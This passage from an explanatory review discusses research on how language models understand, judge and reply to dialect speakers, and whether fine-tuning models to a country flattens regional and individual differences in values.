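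When a legal question has money or a deadline at stake, a chatbot should use all three remedies by asking for the state, looking up its current rule, and naming the state and the date in the answer. Recipes rarely need this much care. Afane and colleagues could correct their official table by reading the statutes, but no text settles what belongs in Founders' stew. A chatbot can give the Coast version, label it as such, and mention that Uplanders use smoked pork and sour cabbage.

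## Dialects: understanding, judging and replying

The tests of recipes and law used questions in standard varieties. A user who writes in a dialect faces three more risks. The model may misunderstand the question, treat the writer as less educated, or answer in the standard variety when the user would have preferred dialect. Reducing one of these risks can increase another, because a model that recognises Bavarian can more easily follow a Bavarian's question but also more easily apply stereotypes about Bavarians.

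Many studies mix dialects within a country with national varieties of a language. Appalachian English and African American English each belong to a region or group within one country. People speak Bavarian in Germany, Austria and northern Italy, but it isn't the standard variety in any of these countries. British, Singaporean and Nigerian English are national varieties, and British English is a standard variety with its own dictionaries, schoolbooks and newspapers. A model's switch to British spelling is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the speech of Newcastle or Cornwall.

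### Understanding a dialect

One way to test understanding is to ask the same question in two varieties. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted exam questions from standard American English into African American English and gave both versions to seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in social science fell from 85.3 to 71.1 per cent. Across the seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 on logic puzzles. The models also gave simpler explanations, with shorter words and sentences, when the question was in African American English.

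A model converted the questions, so some of the loss may come from garbled questions. Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back and put the match in meaning at 93.7 per cent. If the other 6.3 per cent of questions had lost their meaning and the models got all of them wrong, that would explain about 4 of the 11 points lost in social science. People also rarely write exam questions in African American English, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

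Newer models still struggle with local vocabulary. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on local Chinese expressions, using 2,607 multiple-choice questions about usage in five places. A question can have several right answers, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and nothing else. On average, the models got 60.9 per cent right for Taiwan, 58.1 for Mainland China, 54.2 for Malaysia, 39.4 for Hong Kong and 31.5 for Singapore. Each place had its own questions, but harder questions probably don't explain the low Singapore score, because human participants got 79.5 per cent of them right, close to their 83.4 per cent for Taiwan. The best model on Singapore, GPT-5.1, got 57.7 per cent.

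Zheng and colleagues also told five of the models to answer as an expert. This raised accuracy by about 4 points on average for Hong Kong and Singapore, which is small compared with the gap to human scores. The models had some knowledge they weren't using, as Veselovsky and colleagues would expect, but they probably lacked much of the vocabulary.

RegioZH compares Chinese-speaking places, not regions of one country. It treats Mainland China as a single region, so it can't show whether models understand people from Sichuan as well as people from Beijing. The Hong Kong questions are largely in Cantonese, whose grammar and vocabulary differ greatly from Mandarin's, so they test something closer to a second language than a dialect.

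A model may also fail to recognise which variety it is reading. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations. The strongest were right only about 70 per cent of the time, and no model reached 40 per cent on Canadian English. The models usually mistook the smaller varieties for American or British English. Such a mistake can matter, since a British customer who orders red pants wants underwear, not trousers. But it often doesn't matter, because a model can follow a Canadian's request without knowing that she is Canadian.

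Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which speech recognition systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had an error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.

### Judging the speaker

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in different dialects and asked them to judge the speakers, a technique called the matched guise. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models. They gave a model a tweet in African American English or a standard version of it, and compared how likely the model was to attach various traits to the tweet's author (described in Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*). They found that models linked the dialect with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty" but showed little bias when a prompt mentioned race openly. Neither larger models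 nor training on human feedback solved the problem.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) studied seven varieties spoken within Germany: Bavarian, Alemannic, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian, Low German, North Frisian and Saterfrisian. They had GPT-4o translate 50 Wikipedia articles from each variety into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. From earlier surveys of German attitudes, they chose six traits that people associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, rural, temperamental, uneducated and friendly, which is the only clearly positive one.

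The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5 Mini, a German model called Leo-HessianAI, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse. Each prompt presented two writers. In one version, the model saw a passage in dialect and the same passage in standard German. In the other, it saw only a label for each writer, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

For the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five described a trait and five its opposite. For education, the score is

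bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated" + share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated" − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five mean "educated", the bias score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model's choices matched the stereotype every time. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for education when given the passages and 0.98 when given only the labels. Across all models, traits and versions, 113 of 120 scores differed significantly from zero. Most matched the stereotypes, except that the models more often gave the dialect writer the *unfriendly* adjectives.

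In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. The score is the share of stereotypical choices minus the share of opposite ones. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education after reading the passages, so it chose the stereotypical job more than 95 per cent of the time. In this task, the models did treat dialect writers as friendlier, for example by matching them with a "chatty" colleague rather than a "distant" one.

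Bui and colleagues checked whether the models were merely reacting to odd spelling. They damaged standard German passages by changing about half the words, swapping letters or inserting random words. Dialect produced more bias than the damaged text on every trait except friendliness. The topic of the passage made little difference.

In both tasks, the model divided adjectives or jobs between two people who differed only in how they wrote. Even a slight leaning can then determine nearly every answer, so a score near 1 shows that the leaning is consistent but not how strong it is. Real job applications also include qualifications and experience, and Bui and colleagues didn't measure how much dialect would matter alongside them. The "rural" result is partly a fair guess, since dialect speakers are more common outside cities, but that doesn't justify how the model assigned the jobs of farmworker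 and psychiatrist.

Kondapally and colleagues tested whether language models show more dialect bias when they rate two texts together than when they rate each alone. They had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair contained a tweet in African American English and a standard version with the same meaning. The models rated the dialect tweets worse when each tweet appeared alone, and the gap grew when both appeared together, though less consistently in other Llama models. A side-by-side test therefore exaggerates the bias a user would meet in an ordinary chat, but it resembles what happens when an employer has a model rank candidates.

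Both recent studies found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when the prompt named race. Bui and colleagues point out that developers work on racism and sexism but mostly overlook dialect. This would explain the German result, but it explains the American one less well, because the label in the American prompts stood for "African-American Vernacular English", which also names a race.

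Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. When they read dialect passages in the decision task, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference. Bui and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more about the world, including its subtler prejudices. Oldenhof and colleagues also found that Dutch participants and models both linked words from Straattaal, the Dutch urban variety, with people from migrant backgrounds, and that the link was stronger in larger and newer models. But Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant families, so a model with more information about the Netherlands should make that link. The link does harm when it affects a decision about someone, which a word-association test can't detect.

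Attempts to remove the bias have had partial success. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score that it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared the two side by side. Yang, who traced dialect gaps through every part of the training pipeline, reports more generally that single fixes reduce particular measured gaps without closing the underlying one.

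### Replying in the user's variety

People tend to adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. To test whether chat models do the same, Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests, such as for advice, explanations or small talk, each in several forms. Two of the varieties, African American and Appalachian English, belong to groups or regions within the United States. The other four were British English, Australian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian Pidgin. Each request also had a standard American English version with the same content, plus a formal and an informal version.

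They measured matching with a convergence ratio. For British spelling it is

convergence ratio = (rate in replies to British requests − rate in replies to American requests) / (rate in British requests − rate in American requests)

Suppose the British requests contain 5 British spellings per 100 words and the American requests contain none. If the replies contain 0.9 per 100 words for British requests and 0.1 for American ones, the ratio is (0.9 − 0.1) / (5 − 0) = 0.16. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's variety made no difference. For African American grammar, the rate is the share of places where a dialect form could occur that actually contain one. Kou and colleagues ignored phrases the model had copied from the request.

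They applied this to ten families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. These are the ratios for OLMo-2-7B:

| Variety of the request | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal standard English | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
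| African American English | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, left British spelling almost unchanged at 0.060. Formal English was the exception to the decline, since the model still became more formal when the user was formal after preference tuning (0.141).

The drop from pretraining to fine-tuning is less certain than the drop from fine-tuning to preference tuning, because the pretrained model's figures depend heavily on how it is prompted. A pretrained model can't yet hold a conversation, so Kou and colleagues had it continue a written dialogue. When they used the prompt format of the later stages, its ratio for informal English was 0.413 instead of 0.023. The prompt format was the same for fine-tuning and preference tuning, and between those two stages matching of British spelling fell in nine of the ten families and matching of informal English fell in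 all ten.

The table may also understate how much dialect the later stages removed. Its requests were standard English sentences converted by rules into dialect, such as "My boss says the budget been canceled this month." When Kou and colleagues used 225 real tweets in African American English instead, the pretrained model's ratio was 0.003 in the dialogue format but 0.150 in the chat format. After preference tuning, it was 0.009.

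OLMo-2-7B could still write African American English when told to. Its replies then used the dialect's features at 0.567 of the rate in authentic text, compared with 0.009 in its ordinary replies to users of the dialect. For Tülu-3-8B, the two figures were 0.588 and 0.009. The dialect's near-absence from ordinary replies therefore mostly reflects the models' default behavior. The measure only counts features, though, so a reply full of them may still sound wrong.

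Kou and colleagues tested five commercial chatbots (Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and found the same default for African American English but not for every variety. All five had ratios of 0.009 or less for African American English, compared with 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 (GPT-5.3) to 0.502 (Kimi-K2.5) for Nigerian Pidgin. So training a chat model doesn't have to remove every low-prestige variety.

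### What preference tuning rewards

Two models that both answer everyone in standard English could have learned different things. One might have no preference about whom to match, while the other might be closer to matching a British user than a Black American one. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how preference tuning changed the likelihood of each. Their matching bonus is

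bonus = change in preference for the matching reply when the user writes in the variety − change in that preference when the user writes in standard English

"Preference" means the log probability per token of the matching reply minus that of the standard one. If tuning lowers this preference by 0.03 for a dialect user and by 0.01 for a standard user, the bonus is −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02. Tuning has then made the model less likely to reply in dialect to either user, especially the one who writes in dialect.

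The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten families (−0.018 in OLMo-2-7B), while the bonus for British spelling was usually close to zero or positive. After adjusting for how long and how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that tuning favoured British and Australian spelling over African American English and Singlish in all ten families, by 0.020 on average. This difference applies to every token, so over a reply of 100 tokens it multiplies the relative odds by about seven (e² ≈ 7.4).

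This result is tentative because Kou and colleagues added the adjusted comparison after registering their plans. Their registered analysis pointed the same way in nine families, but the effect was clearly above zero in only two. The comparison also compares spelling with grammar and slang, so tuning might favour *colour* over "the budget been canceled" because British English has more prestige, or because a changed letter disturbs a sentence less than a changed verb. Comparing British spelling with the grammar of a British dialect wouldn't separate the two explanations either. Researchers would need a prestigious variety with unusual grammar, or a dialect with low prestige that differs only in spelling.

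Several of Kou and colleagues' other predictions failed. They expected preference tuning to widen the gap between the varieties that models match and those they don't. In the replies, the gap narrowed in all ten families, because models stopped matching almost everyone. They also expected matching to rise gradually as they added training pairs in which the preferred reply matched a dialect user. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 such pairs to 120,000 ordinary ones had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain. Adding 60,000 did have an effect, but the researchers tried that amount only after the planned ones had failed. With 60,000 pairs, the model, OLMo-2-1B, also used dialect with people who had written in standard English, and in one run it used Singlish features more than nine times as densely as the user did.

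Their remedy, calibrated accommodation pairs, uses three versions of the same reply: a standard one, one with roughly as much dialect as the user's request, and one with dialect in every sentence. The training pairs teach three preferences:

- for a dialect user, the moderate reply over the standard one
- for a dialect user, the moderate reply over the heavy one
- for a standard user, the standard reply over the heavy one

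The results for OLMo-2-1B, with the simpler pairs for comparison, were:

| Training pairs | Convergence ratio on untrained features | Density of Singlish compared with the user's | Dialect features per 100 words for standard users | The same when a dialect user asks for standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Simple matching | 0.045 | 2.59 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
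| Calibrated | 0.176 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs raised matching without making the model use dialect with people who write standard English, and the model followed other instructions as well as before. Part of their lead over the simple pairs came from a formatting fix. When the researchers rebuilt the simple pairs with the same fix, matching rose just as much, but the resulting Singlish was ten times as dense as the user's. Calibration therefore helps mainly by keeping the model from overusing dialect.

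Even so, the method met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. It wasn't reliably closer to the user's dialect density than the simple pairs. In African American English, for instance, its replies reached only 17 per cent of the user's density. It also adjusted less to how much dialect a user wrote, and it kept using some dialect after a user had asked for standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it raised matching by just 0.017, short of the researchers' minimum of 0.02.

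### What speakers want, and what a fair default would be

Many speakers don't want a machine to imitate them. In the survey of Black Americans by Sandoval and colleagues, most support went to mainstream English or to a switch that the user controls. *Finding A Voice* (2025), which compared chatbots that used different amounts of African American English, supports their caution. The chatbot that used the most scored clearly worst on every measure, especially inoffensiveness. It differed from the milder versions mainly in its many spellings meant to imitate pronunciation. Participants generally preferred a chatbot that wrote standard English, although giving a spoken chatbot an African American accent brought modest gains. The researchers note that people may simply be used to technology that speaks the standard variety.

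Speakers of German dialects also care more about being understood than about being answered in dialect. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, mostly from Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Seventy-one per cent thought a voice assistant that understood their dialect would be useful, while 48 per cent wanted one that answered in it. For text chatbots, the figures were 52 and 34 per cent. Some worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Most (59 per cent) opposed spellcheckers for their dialect, and several said they wanted to write exactly as people speak where they live.

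Swiss respondents were especially keen on assistants that understand dialect (87 per cent), and speakers of Low German were more open than other Germans and Austrians to chatbots that reply in it. About a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect, so the survey probably overstates general enthusiasm, but leaving them out barely changed which tools were most popular. Most of the tools respondents rated didn't exist. Thirty-one per cent of respondents expected to use their dialect more if suitable technology were available.

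A chatbot can also adopt only some parts of a variety. The linguists and native speakers who worked with Oh and colleagues judged that models shouldn't reproduce up to 90 per cent of a variety's distinctive grammar, including forms that are very common in speech. The researchers still had models adopt local words and spellings, such as *car park* for "parking lot". Most people would see a chatbot that says *car park* to a Briton as helpful rather than as mimicking anyone. This work covered only national varieties, so it's unclear whether Black Americans or Bavarians would feel the same about their own words.

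The objection to models imitating dialect is therefore well founded for written chat, but it doesn't excuse a model that misunderstands dialect or rates people lower for using it. The right default depends on what one thinks is wrong with the current one.

For someone who mainly fears caricature, the fair default is for a chatbot to reply to everyone in standard English and use dialect only on request. It should answer the question without correcting the user's grammar and, unlike rewriting tools that remove dialect, leave the user's own text alone. Equal treatment would also mean dropping British spelling, or accepting that a national standard can be treated differently from a dialect.

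Someone who thinks that constant replies in the standard variety push dialects out of use would want the chatbot to match the user's dialect, but never to use more of it than the user did. Kou and colleagues' calibrated pairs are meant to achieve this, but so far they fall well short for African American English. Matching is also the riskier default for users, because a bad imitation insults people who never asked for one.

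A third view is that speakers should choose. The chatbot would start in the standard variety, offer to switch, and save the answer, perhaps separately for emails and casual chat. The surveys support this view best, and users would have to do little beyond making one decision. But the model would have to stop using dialect when told to, and the one trained on calibrated pairs didn't do that reliably. With such a switch, companies could record how many dialect speakers turn dialect on, and for what, instead of relying on survey answers about imagined tools.

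## Whether aligning a model to a country flattens its regions

Suppose every Coaster in Belmere thinks a wedding should end by midnight, and every Uplander thinks it should last until dawn. Sixty per cent of Belmerians live on the Coast. A model answers the question on behalf of each Belmerian, and researchers count how often its answer matches the person's own:

| How the model answers | Matches on the Coast | Matches in the Uplands | Matches overall |
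|---|---|---|---|
| "Midnight" for everyone | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| "Midnight" for a random 60 per cent of people, "dawn" for the rest | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Each region's own answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As in the earlier example about where newly married couples should live, scoring a model by counting matches rewards it for flattening regional differences only if the prompt leaves out the region or the model hasn't learned what the region implies about the answer.

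Even then, fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model answer "midnight" for everyone. For each training example, supervised fine-tuning normally penalises a model by −log of the probability it assigned to the example's answer. If 60 per cent of the examples say "midnight" and the model assigns that answer a probability of *p*, the average penalty is

−0.6 × log *p* − 0.4 × log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so a well-trained model still gives "dawn" a probability of 40 per cent. If the model is then set to always output its most probable answer, a setting called temperature 0, the 60 to 40 split becomes 100 to 0 and the Uplanders' answer disappears. Flattened answers can therefore come from the training or from how answers are later chosen from the model's probabilities.

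### Six models before and after tuning

The main experiment is by Zhang and colleagues. They had each of six small models (4 to 9 billion parameters) answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan and Uruguay. They then fine-tuned the models on other respondents' answers and repeated the test. Their scores for alignment (similarity to real people's answers) and diversity (dissimilarity between personas from different countries) are multiplied by 100 here.

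Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell sharply. The table also shows how often each model gave the most common human answer, and how many different answers it used per question:

| Model | Diversity | Most common human answer | Answers used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
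| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Training without the American and Australian respondents gave similar results, with diversity between 0.5 and 10.6, so those two countries weren't the cause.

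Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale count as only one third dissimilar, so a diversity of 10 could mean that 30 per cent of pairs differ. For questions with ordered options, scores this low therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that personas from different countries get identical answers more than 90 per cent of the time. The loss is still severe, since Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave almost everyone the same answer to a given question after tuning.

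Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models settled on the majority's answer, but the evidence for this is weaker. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100 per cent in the third column, and the tuned models scored 48 to 58. On one question, about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for everybody. The researchers explain this as a cautious choice that is close to most people's answers, but "trust somewhat" is closer. It would have scored about 79 on their similarity measure, against 74 for the answer the models gave.

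The training data may explain some of these odd choices. The researchers picked training respondents whose answers varied, so unpopular answers may have been more common in training than among the public. Whatever the reason, the models did more than copy the largest group's answers.

The researchers collected the answers at temperature 0, so even a tuned model that had learned every country's split correctly would have given only its most probable answer. Tuning did change something, because the untuned models' answers varied more at the same setting. But some of that variety was probably error, since the untuned models also matched people less well. To find out how much variety the tuned models had lost, researchers would have to look at the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

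The human score of 37.9 is a doubtful target too. Two people from different countries often disagree for the same reasons as two people from the same country. Suppose 70 per cent of Belmerians and 60 per cent of people in neighbouring Tarn would answer yes to a question. A Belmerian and a Tarner picked at random would disagree 46 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). A model that knows only each person's country does best by answering "yes" for everyone, which gives it a diversity of zero. Nearly all of the variety it leaves out is disagreement between individuals, because the countries are only ten points apart. Most of the variation in values lies between individuals, so much of the diversity missing from the tuned models may also be individual disagreement.

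Some groups fared worse than the averages suggest. Qwen2.5's alignment with the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched least well fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure across all the model families, but alignment with this group rose in three of the six models when the training data included every country. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the Americans and Australians.

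Models without any cultural tuning can also understate differences between countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) had four models predict people's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health and country. Adjusted for the other facts, real country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models predicted much smaller gaps, even though the prompts named the country.

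### Whether the cause lies in how networks learn

Zhang and colleagues suggest that flattening results from a general tendency in neural networks. They hypothesize that after pretraining, fine-tuning can change a network in only a few independent directions, which makes the change "low-rank". Common answers would take up these few directions, and finer differences between cultures would be lost.

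To test this, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, then pooled the results into one list from before tuning and one from after. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons on the first list were still on the second. For most models, the second list had fewer than half as many new neurons as the first list had in total. The tuned models therefore relied on a smaller and largely different set of neurons.

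This fits the hypothesis but is only suggestive. A count of active neurons doesn't measure rank, because a single direction can involve thousands of neurons and a hundred neurons can combine in many ways. A model could also use fewer neurons because it has come to give everyone the same answer, rather than the reverse. Tuning the same models on something unrelated to culture would help show whether the neurons change as much. Zhang and colleagues offer the analysis as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause.

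### Individuals and group averages

Developers can also align a model by telling it about the user. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether this makes a model's answers fit the person or merely the groups the person belongs to. They used the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics. They ran the test on seven models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1.

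Accuracy here is the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own. Adding a profile raised it in five of the seven models, from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues then computed

homogenization rate = share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are

The typical answer to each question is the median of the group's answers. With profiles, GPT-5.1's answers were closer than the real person's to the typical answers 80.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 83.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B but only 28.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. As a human baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group, who was closer about half the time, as you'd expect when comparing two people picked at random.

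They also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones for every trait in the profiles. So those models were moving towards the person's own group, not just towards answers that are common everywhere.

But a good predictor with little information should move towards the group average. If answers vary around the average with a variance of *v*, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of *v*, while using a random group member's answer as the prediction gives 2*v*. The random member's answers would have a homogenization rate of 50 per cent, which is the human baseline, and a model that always gave the typical answers would have a rate of 100 per cent. The baseline suits a model meant to simulate a population, but a model meant to guess one person's views should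 exceed it.

The reply from Zhong and colleagues rests on Qwen2.5 7B. Profiles lowered its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55, yet its homogenization rate was still 69.4 per cent, so better prediction can't explain why this model moved towards the average. The point is fair for this model but doesn't apply to the five whose accuracy rose. Even for Qwen2.5 7B, only three of the six traits passed the shuffling test, so part of its movement may have been a general drift towards middling answers.

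Another of their measurements is better evidence of stereotyping. In five models, the distance between the typical answers of different groups was 1.03 to 1.77 times as large as among real people. Good prediction might make the members of a group too similar, but it shouldn't push the groups further apart. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was 0.95, so its high homogenization rate could reflect good prediction.

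### Conversations instead of profiles

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations. In these, a user asked a chatbot for advice on careers or investment and mentioned facts such as age and occupation in passing. Homogenization fell in all seven models, from 66 to 44 per cent on average and from 81 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.1. The researchers think that a compact list of traits prompts a model to give answers typical of the group, and that a conversation weakens this effect.

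For some models, the rate fell as the conversation got longer. On career advice, GPT-5.1's rate was 85 per cent after one turn and 81 per cent after three, then dropped to 24 per cent after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell gradually, while Qwen2.5 72B's was still 73 per cent after five turns.

Less typical answers don't necessarily match the person better. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.61 with profiles but 0.54 after the career conversations and 0.57 after the investment ones. GPT-5 had written the users' side of the conversations from the profiles, so the conversations could reveal little about a person's values that the profiles didn't. They could, however, reveal the person's country, as in one published example where the profile gives the man's location as "Europe" but he mentions Serbia in the conversation.

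The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations and four of the models. For three of those models, the answers were reliably further from the typical ones with the conversations than with profiles. But this test measured only that distance, not whether the answers suited the people better.

The profiles gave only a continent, so these results don't show what happens to regions within a country. If the same pattern holds for regions, telling a model that someone is an Uplander could make it portray Uplanders as too alike and, with some models, too different from Coasters. Aligning a model to individuals through short profiles could then exaggerate regional differences instead of erasing them.

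### Models adapted to India

A government or company that wants a national model usually starts by adapting an existing one to local languages. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six Indian models with six general ones. For four of the Indian models, they could also test the general model it came from, using 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs:

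| General model | Indian version | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Aryabhatta's gain is about one question. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether passing the salt with the left hand is acceptable, Sarvam-M got 35 per cent right and its parent model got 61 per cent. Guessing would have scored 33 per cent.

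The Indian models didn't give noticeably Indian answers to questions about values either. Agarwal and colleagues tested them on 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ. In English, three of the Indian models leaned towards the American answers, and none leaned clearly towards the Indian ones. Asking in Hindi moved two models slightly towards Indian opinion. In a separate comparison on ten World Values Survey questions, the average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than those of any of the six models were, unless the researchers changed the prompts.

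Part of the loss of knowledge may be unrelated to India. Gajendra also dropped from 69 to 59 per cent on questions about the United States, which suggests that its training made it worse in general. Developers had built several of the Indian models on parent models that couldn't yet follow instructions, while the researchers tested versions of the parents that could.

The developers also mostly trained these models on languages rather than on a population's answers. At least three of the six learned from instructions machine-translated from English. *Fluent but Foreign* therefore doesn't test the kind of alignment that Zhang and colleagues studied, though it is evidence against assuming that a model with an Indian name and fluent Hindi is more accurate about India. Because its data treat India as one unit, it also can't show whether a model adapted mainly to Hindi lost more accuracy about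 Tamil Nadu than about Delhi.

The pattern also appears outside India. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared the Arabic model Jais, the Russian model YandexGPT and Airavata with four general models on how well they predicted survey answers from people in the local models' home countries. The local models did well on some prompts, but none consistently beat the strongest general models.

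### The case for aligning to countries

Country-level alignment can work when the training data reflect what people in the country value. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples, each with a dilemma, a reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. It then used preference tuning to make separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

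They tested these models against GLOBE, a survey of managers that scores countries on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Tuning reduced the average error by 15.7 per cent for Japan and by up to 27.7 per cent for India. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the error by at most 6.3 per cent, and those gains could have been due to chance.

Raters in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, and judged the tuned model's reply more typical of their country 66 per cent of the time. The figure was 72 per cent in India, 71 in Japan and 58 in Brazil, where the result could have been due to chance. The test used the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

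Agarwal and colleagues warn that the five tuned models were much more alike than the five countries are. The models showed only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, or 30 per cent when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead. The tuning created these differences, though they were far too small. All five models began as copies of the same one, and before tuning they would have shown no variation unless the prompt named a country. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as lost diversity.

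This makes the result less alarming than that of Zhang and colleagues, where one model answered for all 14 countries and became less varied. It also suggests that training separate national models is one way to preserve differences between countries. *PLURAL*'s training examples preserved most of the variety among people within each country. But the evaluation compared each model with a national average, so it doesn't show whether the models learned that variety.

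A person's country partly predicts how closely a language model's answers to value questions match their own. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put such questions to ten commercial systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without assigning them a persona. They then measured how closely the answers agreed with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variance in agreement, depending on the system. This was at least as much as 15 personal traits, including education, income and religion, explained together. Country and traits combined explained 28 to 43 per cent, so each explained some variance that the other did not.

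Wightman and colleagues didn't test regions, but they compared cities with villages and farms and found no clear pattern. Country also mattered much less for most systems on 21 questions about abstract values, such as how important it is to be creative or to follow rules. It may matter even less in everyday requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) looked at which replies people in several countries preferred. Preferences varied widely within each country, and two dimensions of values that separate countries in the World Values Survey didn't explain how these preferences differed between countries.

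### Matching the whole range of answers

Developers can train a model to reproduce how often people give each answer, instead of rewarding it for matching one person at a time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this aim distributional pluralism. It treats whose answers to match as a separate choice, and the group could be everyone, a country or region, or a smaller group.

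*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on the share of each country's respondents who chose each survey answer. After training, the models predicted these shares better than they had from a prompt alone, even for countries and questions that weren't in the training data. They generalized less well to new questions than to new countries.

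Matching a country's distribution doesn't by itself preserve differences between its regions. In the wedding example, a model that answers "midnight" for a random 60 per cent of Belmerians matches the national distribution, but it is wrong for 40 per cent of Coasters and 60 per cent of Uplanders. The model still gives the minority answer, but no longer connects it with the region where people hold it. To preserve regional differences, the training has to use each region's distribution.

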